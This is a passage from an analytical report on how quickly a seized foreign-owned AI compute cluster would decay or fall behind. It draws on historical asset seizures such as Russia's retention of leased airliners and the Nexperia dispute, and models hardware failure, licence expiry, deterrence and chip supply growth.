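When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying more than 500 aircraft leased from foreign owners. The European Union banned the supply of aircraft and parts and gave leasing companies until March 28 to end their contracts. Boeing and Airbus stopped providing parts and technical support. In mid-March, Russia passed a law allowing airlines to register these aircraft domestically, and it kept about 400 of them.

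Suppliers had cut off support before Russia seized the aircraft, so the threat of losing that support could not deter the seizure. Returning the aircraft would have left Russian airlines with far fewer planes and no promise that supplies would resume.

The domestic network was still operating a month later. Russia's aviation regulator counted about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and 105 million in 2023, and the total returned to about 111 million in 2024. Much of the early fall happened because European countries had closed their airspace to Russian airlines and Russia had closed airports near Ukraine, not because airlines lacked parts.

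The Russian government expected some decay. Reuters reported that in June 2022 it advised airlines to strip some aircraft for parts so that the others could keep flying at least through 2025. Reuters also found that Aeroflot was already taking parts from a nearly new Airbus A350. Airlines got other parts through middlemen. Using customs records, Reuters calculated in 2023 that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts had reached Russian airlines since May 2022, through countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and China. Aeroflot also sent an Airbus for repairs to Iran, where mechanics had decades of practice working around sanctions.

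The newest aircraft have been among the hardest to maintain. By late 2024, about half of Russia's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were out of service, largely because only a few foreign workshops can overhaul their engines. Older models with more familiar engines kept flying. In September 2025, Russia asked the UN's aviation agency to ease the restrictions on safety grounds, which suggests the cut-off was still causing problems after three and a half years.

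Some owners eventually took money instead of their aircraft. In 2023 AerCap, the largest aircraft leasing company, accepted $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 aircraft and five engines. Such settlements can weaken a cut-off if they also restore the seizer's legal access to parts, but these did not lift the sanctions.

### Nexperia, 2025

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips, including many that carmakers use. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law that let it block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and gave a trustee control of nearly all Wingtech's shares in Nexperia. This was milder than a seizure, because the state did not occupy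 a factory or take ownership.

Nexperia makes most of its wafers, the silicon discs that hold unfinished chips, in Germany and Britain. But it sent about 70 percent of its European output to China, mainly to a plant in Dongguan, to be cut up and packaged. On October 4 China banned exports from that plant. The wafer factories still worked, but much of what they made could no longer reach customers as finished chips. By the end of October, Honda had stopped production at a factory in Mexico, and other carmakers were warning of shortages.

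Nexperia's European management in turn stopped sending wafers to Dongguan on October 26, in a dispute over payment and control, and the Chinese operation began looking for wafers from Chinese manufacturers. The European side had some packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, but not enough to replace Dongguan quickly. China started to allow some exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19.

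The company's two halves continued to operate separately after the permits were restored. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation and kept the former chief executive suspended. By then, each half was trying to build or buy the production stage it had lost, which takes longer than resuming shipments but makes the next cut-off less effective.

The Dutch law was meant to keep essential goods available, so the government is very unlikely to have intended a shortage. It had legal control of the head office, but most of the products passed through a production stage in another country, where it had no such control.

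### The claim that nobody could run a captured TSMC

In the summer of 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion of Taiwan would leave the company's factories "not operable" because they depended on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and fault diagnosis. Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, made a similar argument that October in dismissing suggestions that anyone would need to blow up the factories.

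Nobody has tested Liu's claim, and he had an obvious interest in making it. The factories' dependence on outside support also may not deter an invasion. *Broken Nest* (2021), by the strategists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories if China invaded, which would make little sense if everyone already expected them to be worthless to a conqueror. Two months before Liu's interview, Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a Chinese state think tank, publicly called for China to seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. An invader might also want the factories mainly to deny their output to others, in which case it would matter little to the invader if they stopped working.

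Liu's engineering argument is strong for the most advanced production. Making a leading-edge chip takes more than a thousand steps over about three months, and an error at any step can ruin the chip. The machines need constant adjustment, often with help from their makers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its most advanced machines remotely. Older production lines are easier to run, and China has many engineers who know how, so "not operable" may be too strong for TSMC's factories as a whole.

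A chip factory also consumes much more material than a cluster. TSMC's largest factories process at least 100,000 wafers a month, or about 3,300 a day. A blank wafer 300 millimetres across weighs about 128 grams, so one such factory needs about 420 kilograms of very pure silicon every day, plus the acids, gases and light-sensitive coatings used at each stage. Some of those coatings keep for only a few months, which limits how much a seizer could store. Production stops when any essential material runs out, even if every machine works.

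Apart from electricity and water, a running cluster uses up almost nothing. Its raw material is data, which it can reuse. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 25 replacements a day, weighing perhaps 50 kilograms if each weighed 2 kilograms. If they did not arrive, the cluster would lose 0.025 percent of its capacity that day and keep running on the rest. Liu's claim could therefore be right about chip factories but have little bearing on clusters.

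### Which losses stopped output at once

How quickly each asset declined depended mostly on how often it needed the missing input. Abadan needed a tanker for every cargo, and Nexperia needed packaging for every chip. Without them, output could continue only until storage filled up. An aircraft that needs a spare part today may not need another for months, so fleets that lost their supply of parts shrank gradually, and taking parts from other aircraft slowed the decline further.

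| Withdrawn input | Effect on output | Nearest equivalent in a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Tankers and buyers (Abadan) | Refinery closed within weeks | Outside customers for computing |
| Pilots (Suez) | Little visible effect | Engineers whom the host can replace |
| Parts and technicians (F-14s) | From about 60 working aircraft to 25 in six years | Replacement accelerators and vendor repairs |
| Missiles (F-14s) | Main weapon lost when the stock ran out | Stored licences or diesel |
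| Parts and technical support (airliners) | Total traffic recovered within about two years, but some newer jets stopped flying | Repairs that only the maker can do |
| Packaging in another country (Nexperia) | Shortages within weeks | Control software run from abroad |

A cluster of purchased servers with local power most resembles the airliners and the F-14s. It is less exposed to a boycott than Abadan was, because its output travels by cable and the host can use all of it at home. Iran couldn't have burned 242 million barrels of oil a year, but a government with a model to train can use as much computing as it can get. A host that seized a cluster to earn money from foreign customers would be more vulnerable, because many of them would leave and others might pay the former owners, as most shipping companies did at Suez.

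To make a seized cluster stop as Abadan and Nexperia did, the owners would have to keep control of something it needs all the time, such as power from a neighbouring country, an expiring licence or remote control software. Replacement chips are not needed continuously. Even a fast stop would not determine how the host responded. Iran lost nearly all its oil exports and still refused for two years to settle.

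### Seizures that never happened

These cases are a biased sample because they leave out any government that expected a cut-off to ruin the asset and therefore didn't seize it. More research on each case would not remove this bias. Suppose 20 governments were tempted to seize a foreign asset, and a cut-off would cripple the asset in 12 of the countries but not in the other eight. If ten of the 12 foresaw this and held back, there would be ten seizures to study, eight of them apparently successful. A historian might conclude that seizers cope with a cut-off 80 percent of the time, when only 40 percent of the tempted governments could have done so.

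Kuwait and Iraq are possible examples of governments that were deterred from seizing oil assets. Saudi Arabia had agreed in 1950 to split profits equally with its American oil company. Kuwait made a similar agreement in November 1951, a month after the last Britons left Abadan, and Iraq followed in 1952. Neither Kuwait nor Iraq nationalized its oil industry at the time. The idle refinery at Abadan may have deterred them, or half the profits may have satisfied them. The companies also had a new reason to offer better terms, so both explanations could be true.

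The bias affects the Iranian and Russian cases less than the others. Iran did not base its break with the United States on how long its F-14s would last, and Russia had already lost access to Western parts when it kept the airliners. These cases are therefore better evidence of how fast complicated machines decay without their makers' support than of how often the prospect of decay prevents a seizure.

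## How much a seizer gains before the cluster decays

Iran had fewer and fewer working F-14s after the supply cut-off, but it still used them through most of its war with Iraq. The gain from a seized cluster likewise depends on how much work the machines do before they fail.

The earlier formula for usable capacity, C(t) = exp(−λt), gives the fraction of accelerators still working at any moment. Adding up their work from the cut-off to time T gives:

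W = N(1 − exp(−λT))/λ

N is the number of accelerators at the start, and λ is the rate at which they permanently fail. If T is in years and λ is per year, W is in chip-years, where one chip-year is the work one chip does in a year. An undamaged cluster would do N × T chip-years of work. The table shows what share of that total a seizer would get.

| Kind of decay | Over 90 days | Over one year | Over three years |
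|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of GPUs fail a year | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 2% of servers fail a month | 97% | 89% | 71% |
| 5% of servers fail a month | 93% | 75% | 46% |
| A 30-day licence that holds | 33% | 8% | 3% |
| A 7-day licence that holds | 8% | 2% | Under 1% |

Wear reduces the seizer's gain by less than the failure rates suggest, because a chip that fails in the eleventh month has already done ten months of work. A cluster that loses 22 percent of its servers over a year loses only 11 percent of the year's output. If the seizer lost 2 percent of the remaining servers each month and ran the cluster until the last one died, it would get about four years' worth of the full cluster's work.

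The licence figures are maximums for a host that has no stored licences and runs the chips at full speed until the current licence expires. They also hold only if the host can't bypass the licence check. If the host found a flaw after six months and used it to unlock every chip, it would get 58 percent of the first year's work instead of 8 percent, and 86 percent of three years' work instead of 3 percent, ignoring wear.

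### Ninety days on 100,000 GPUs

Researchers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. At its peak an H100 performs 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> a second, the figure that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use for the H800, an export version with the same peak speed. Real jobs reach only part of the peak because the chips spend time waiting for data. If a cluster of 100,000 H100s ran at 40 percent of its peak for 90 days, the sum would be:

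- Peak speed: 100,000 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 9.89 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second
- Speed at 40 percent utilization: 3.96 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second
- Total over 90 days (7.78 million seconds): 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Losing 2 percent of the servers each month would reduce the total by 3 percent. Utilization matters far more. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilization for ordinary training, partly because the H800 exchanges data more slowly than the H100, which would give a total of 1.2 to 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>. For reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results, they assume 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. A seizer with mediocre engineers could therefore lose more computing to poor utilization in three months than to broken chips in a year.

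The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in the first half of 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 40 percent utilization, the seized cluster would perform as many operations in 146 days with no failures, or in 154 days if it lost 2 percent of its servers a month.

Wear matters more when the job is large relative to the cluster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a collection of growth rates last updated in November 2026, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would take the same 100,000 GPUs two years if none failed, and about two years and nine months at the 2 percent failure rate. By then the leading developers would presumably have moved on to even larger runs.

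### Falling behind the leaders

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. At that rate it doubles every nine months, so a cluster that gets no new chips loses half its performance relative to the leading clusters in nine months, even if nothing breaks. Wear alone would take 34 months to halve the cluster's capacity if it removed 2 percent a month, or more than seven years at the rate derived from Llama 3.

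Growth and wear combine in a simple way. If the leaders grow by a factor of g each year, the seized cluster's size relative to theirs is:

R(t) = exp(−λt)/g<sup>t</sup>

If the cluster was level with the leaders when it was seized, R starts at 1. If g is 2.5 and the cluster loses 2 percent a month to wear, R falls to 0.31 after a year. Growth elsewhere accounts for about four-fifths of the decline and wear for the rest.

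More recent estimates show growth at least as fast. Epoch AI calculates that the size of the largest single data center has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. That estimate is based on only ten observations, several of them of the same sites as they expanded. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors in size and date, 90 percent of the results were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

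| Yearly growth of the leaders | Time to lose half its standing, no wear | With 2% of servers lost a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 10 months | 7.7 months |
| 2.5-fold | 9.1 months | 7.2 months |
| 3.3-fold | 7 months | 5.8 months |
| 5.1-fold | 5.1 months | 4.4 months |

In September 2024, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest AI data center, with computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100s. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million. A cluster that had stayed at Colossus 1's 2024 size would have had 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

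In practice, a seized cluster would also fall behind in jumps. Epoch AI expects no data center to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when two planned American sites would have more than twice its capacity. A host that seized a cluster the size of Colossus 2 at the end of 2026 might stay level with the leaders for most of a year, then fall to about 40 percent of the largest site's capacity by January 2028. An average growth rate would mislead the host's planners, who need to know when the next big site will open.

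It may be better to compare a seized cluster with a company's total computing than with a single site, since companies use many data centers at once and can network several of them for one job. By that measure, a cluster's relative size has shrunk faster. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives median estimates of OpenAI's computing equivalent to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. Over that period, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have gone from nearly all of OpenAI's capacity to 6 percent of it.

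This pace of growth may not last. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to become the main limit, because the leading cluster of 2030 would need 9 GW if the trend they found continued. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, a frozen cluster would take 20 months to lose half its standing.

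Smuggled chips would help only partly. Pilz and colleagues attribute about half of the growth to more chips and half to better ones, with each multiplying performance by 1.6 a year. If a host bought enough older chips to match the growth in numbers, its performance relative to the leading clusters would still halve in about 18 months.

### Old chips still earn money

Relative decline doesn't make a cluster useless, as the rental market showed in 2026. The rental price of H100s, which went on sale in 2022, rose by almost 40 percent in five months, although in late 2025 most observers had expected it to keep falling as Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier, some through 2028. When it looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left.

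At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, 100,000 H100s would bring in about $2.1 billion a year. A loss of 2 percent a month would reduce the first year's income to about $1.8 billion. A host that used the machines itself would save the rent it would otherwise have paid, provided it could have found machines to rent.

These prices partly reflect a shortage. SemiAnalysis reports that expensive memory drove up the cost of new servers, which led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters. New chips are far better value when customers can get them. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) find that, when both are in their best configurations for answering users' requests, each GPU in a GB300 rack handles about 17 times as much text as an H100 at the same numerical precision and costs about 70 percent more to own and run. A glut of new chips could therefore bring H100 rents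 down quickly.

Better software can also raise the output of a host's existing chips. In one test by Nishball and colleagues, three software improvements raised the output of the same B300 chips from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second per GPU. A fourteenfold gain would make up for almost 11 years of failures at 2 percent a month. A seizer whose cluster already ran well would already have most of this gain, but new methods keep appearing, and many are public. Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve about threefold a year, with a range of two to six. If a host could use all of that progress, the cluster's effective training capacity after a year could be 2.4 times what it was on the first day, despite the loss of 22 percent of its servers.

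The host would still fall behind, because the leaders would have the same methods and better chips. It would fall behind faster in capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, than in raw computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### What the seizer wants the cluster for

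A host that wants **one short training run** would lose little to wear or relative decline. Training runs have been getting longer by about 40 percent a year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. Over nine months, a cluster losing 2 percent of its servers a month would still do 91 percent of its normal work.

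Only a licence or a power cut would bite in time, and even a 30-day licence could be too long. If the owners had completed two-thirds of a 90-day run when the host seized the cluster, the remaining 30 days of work would fit exactly within the permission. With a seven-day licence, the host would have to strike in the last week. The owners could therefore shorten the allowance as an important run nears its end, when the cluster is most tempting, if they accept a greater risk of accidental stoppages. (No cut-off recovers a model whose weights the host has already copied.)

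**Months of research** would require much more computing than a single training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent over slightly later periods. The companies spent the rest on experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released.

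On those proportions, a host that wanted to develop a new model, rather than finish someone else's, would need roughly four to ten times the computing of the final run. For a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that would take 13 to 31 months on 100,000 undamaged H100s, or 15 months to four years at a 2 percent monthly loss. These estimates are rough, because Denain and Wu measured spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

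Relative decline matters most here, because the leading clusters would grow about threefold in the 15 months of the quickest case, and the host would finish with a model designed for an earlier generation of hardware. A follower can skip some experiments by copying what has worked elsewhere, which might explain MiniMax's higher share. But a government content to follow would have less reason to seize a leading cluster.

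For **years of service**, the host needs a steady supply of computing, perhaps to run a finished model for its ministries, hospitals or police, but it doesn't need to keep up with the leaders. Wear and the loss of vendor support would limit this use only slowly. At the 2 percent rate, the host would still get 71 percent of the normal work over three years. Its running costs would rise relative to those of newer clusters. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading clusters' computing per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 each year, so after three years a new cluster would do about 2.4 times as much with the same electricity. A host with cheap domestic power could tolerate that. A licence that held would end the service within weeks, but the host would have years to break it.

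A host that seizes the cluster for **denial**, to keep the other owners from using it, achieves that aim on the first day, and no form of decay undoes it. A licence even helps the host, because once the owners stop renewing it nobody can use the machines. Denial is limited by how fast the owners can replace the machines. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the owners' total were due to triple again and they lost half of what they had at the start of the year, they would end the year with 83 percent of what they had planned, provided deliveries continued. Denial would work much better if the host could also stop the deliveries.

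### When the loss would deter

A host compares what it expects from seizing the cluster with what it would get by leaving it alone. The prospect of a cut-off deters when:

(1 − p)U + pD − L < H

U is the value of the work the host would get if nobody cut the cluster off, and D is the value if somebody did. The host puts the probability of an effective cut-off at p. L is the value of everything else the host would lose by seizing the cluster, such as future chips, trade and reputation, and H is the value of its normal share in the jointly owned cluster.

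Suppose the host already receives 20 percent of the cluster's computing under the agreement (an invented figure) and plans one year ahead. Measured in years of work by the whole cluster, U is 1 and H is 0.2. D is 0.89 when servers fail at 2 percent a month, and 0.08 with a 30-day licence that the host can't bypass. The table shows how large L would have to be to deter the seizure.

| Consequence of the cut-off | Cut-off 80% likely | Cut-off certain |
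|---|---|---|
| 2% of servers fail a month | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| The 30-day licence ends the work | 0.06 | Nothing |

At the rental price of H100s, 0.71 of a year's work by 100,000 GPUs is worth about $1.5 billion, and 0.06 of a year's work is worth about $130 million. Making the cut-off certain would do little to make wear a stronger deterrent, because the host would still keep most of the year's computing. It would make the licence a much stronger deterrent. If L were zero, the licence would deter this host only if the host thought the cut-off was at least 87 percent likely to work.

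Market prices probably understate what the computing would be worth to a government that believes the next year will decide who leads in AI. If it valued the computing at ten times the rental price, the penalties needed to offset wear would also rise tenfold, to about $15 billion, but its actual losses from sanctions would stay the same. A licence that was certain to hold would still deter seizure, because it would take away the computing, however much the host valued it.

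Wear deters seizure more over a longer period, but still not enough. Over three years at the 2 percent rate, D is 71 percent of the full amount, while the host's honest share is still 20 percent. Losing access to the next generation of chips would make up the difference only if the host expected to receive enough of them.

### Stockpiles and deadlines

Stockpiling helps the host much more against an expiring licence than against wear. In the earlier example, about 2,900 spare servers would keep all 11,875 working servers running for a year, raising the host's computing from 89 to 100 percent of a full year's. Against a 30-day licence, one extra set of stored permissions would double it from 8 to 16 percent, and twelve sets would cover the year. Permissions are also small files that are easy to hide, so the owners have more reason to prevent a stockpile of permissions than one of servers.

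An expiry date can also hurry a host into a seizure. Suppose a trade quarrel convinces the host that the owners will stop renewing the licence in 30 days. If the host does nothing, it gets 20 percent of the cluster for those 30 days and then nothing. If it seizes the cluster at once, it gets the whole cluster for 30 days, and perhaps longer if it can break the licence. The owners' threat not to renew would have reduced H, which is what made restraint worthwhile.

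The owners could reduce this danger by renewing the host's permission automatically, even during ordinary disputes, and stopping only after a seizure. Daily renewals would also help, because the permission would never run low while the agreement was working. A supply agreement with a fixed end date creates a similar problem over a longer period. In the agreement's last year, the host has few promised deliveries left to lose, so the owners should negotiate an extension well before then.

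Relative decline also puts some time pressure on the host. A cluster is worth most, compared with those elsewhere, just after a large delivery of new chips. A host has a reason to wait if it expects more deliveries, but if it expects them to stop, it has a reason to seize the cluster before it falls further behind.

A deadline can also do harm after the seizure. If permission to run the cluster lasted 30 more days and training needed 25 of them, a government would have only five days to investigate a fault or test whether the finished model was safe.

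### A model of destroyed data centers

The closest published estimate of what a state would lose if it lost its computing comes from a model of military strikes, not seizures. The model tests the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will not let a rival develop superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at every strategically important task. According to the summary in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the great powers would stop the rival with cyberattacks on its data centers or even strikes on its computing and power infrastructure.

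The model forecasts how much computing the United States and China will have, and how quickly that computing will produce better AI methods. It then removes part of the computing and calculates how much later each country reaches a given level of AI. The delay is roughly one to five years. For attacks in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario.

When a country's stock of AI chips is growing fast, cutting off new chips for a year can reduce its computing more than destroying 90 percent of the stock it already has. For example, a country whose stock would have tripled over the year would still end it with 70 percent of its planned computing if it lost 90 percent of its original stock but received every planned delivery. If it lost nothing but received no deliveries, it would have only 33 percent, or 26 percent if servers failed at 2 percent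 a month.

In the model, attacks on the few factories that make and package advanced chips caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long as attacks on data centers alone. They worked best early on, because later the country would already have installed most of the computing it needed. An embargo after a seizure should likewise hurt a host that still needed several more generations of chips, but not one that had waited until the cluster was large enough for its purpose.

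A large state can also concentrate its remaining computing on one project. In the model, giving 90 percent of the surviving computing to the country's leading project almost cancelled the delay from a combined attack on data centers and factories. The United States would have the same option after an embargo. With 10 million H100-equivalents on its territory, the figure assumed earlier, it could give one project about five times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That would equal nearly two years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. A Gulf or European host would have far less computing to concentrate.

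The model's estimated delay of one to five years depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the country keeps building data centers on its original schedule. Investors might not pay for data centers that an enemy is bombing, and if construction slowed, the delay would be longer. The second is that AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, so that even a reduced stock of chips produces rapid progress. If they speed it up less, chips matter more and the delay would probably grow. The second assumption also matters for a seizure, because if a few months of computing could set off very fast progress, a seizer might get all it wanted before losing even a tenth of its servers.
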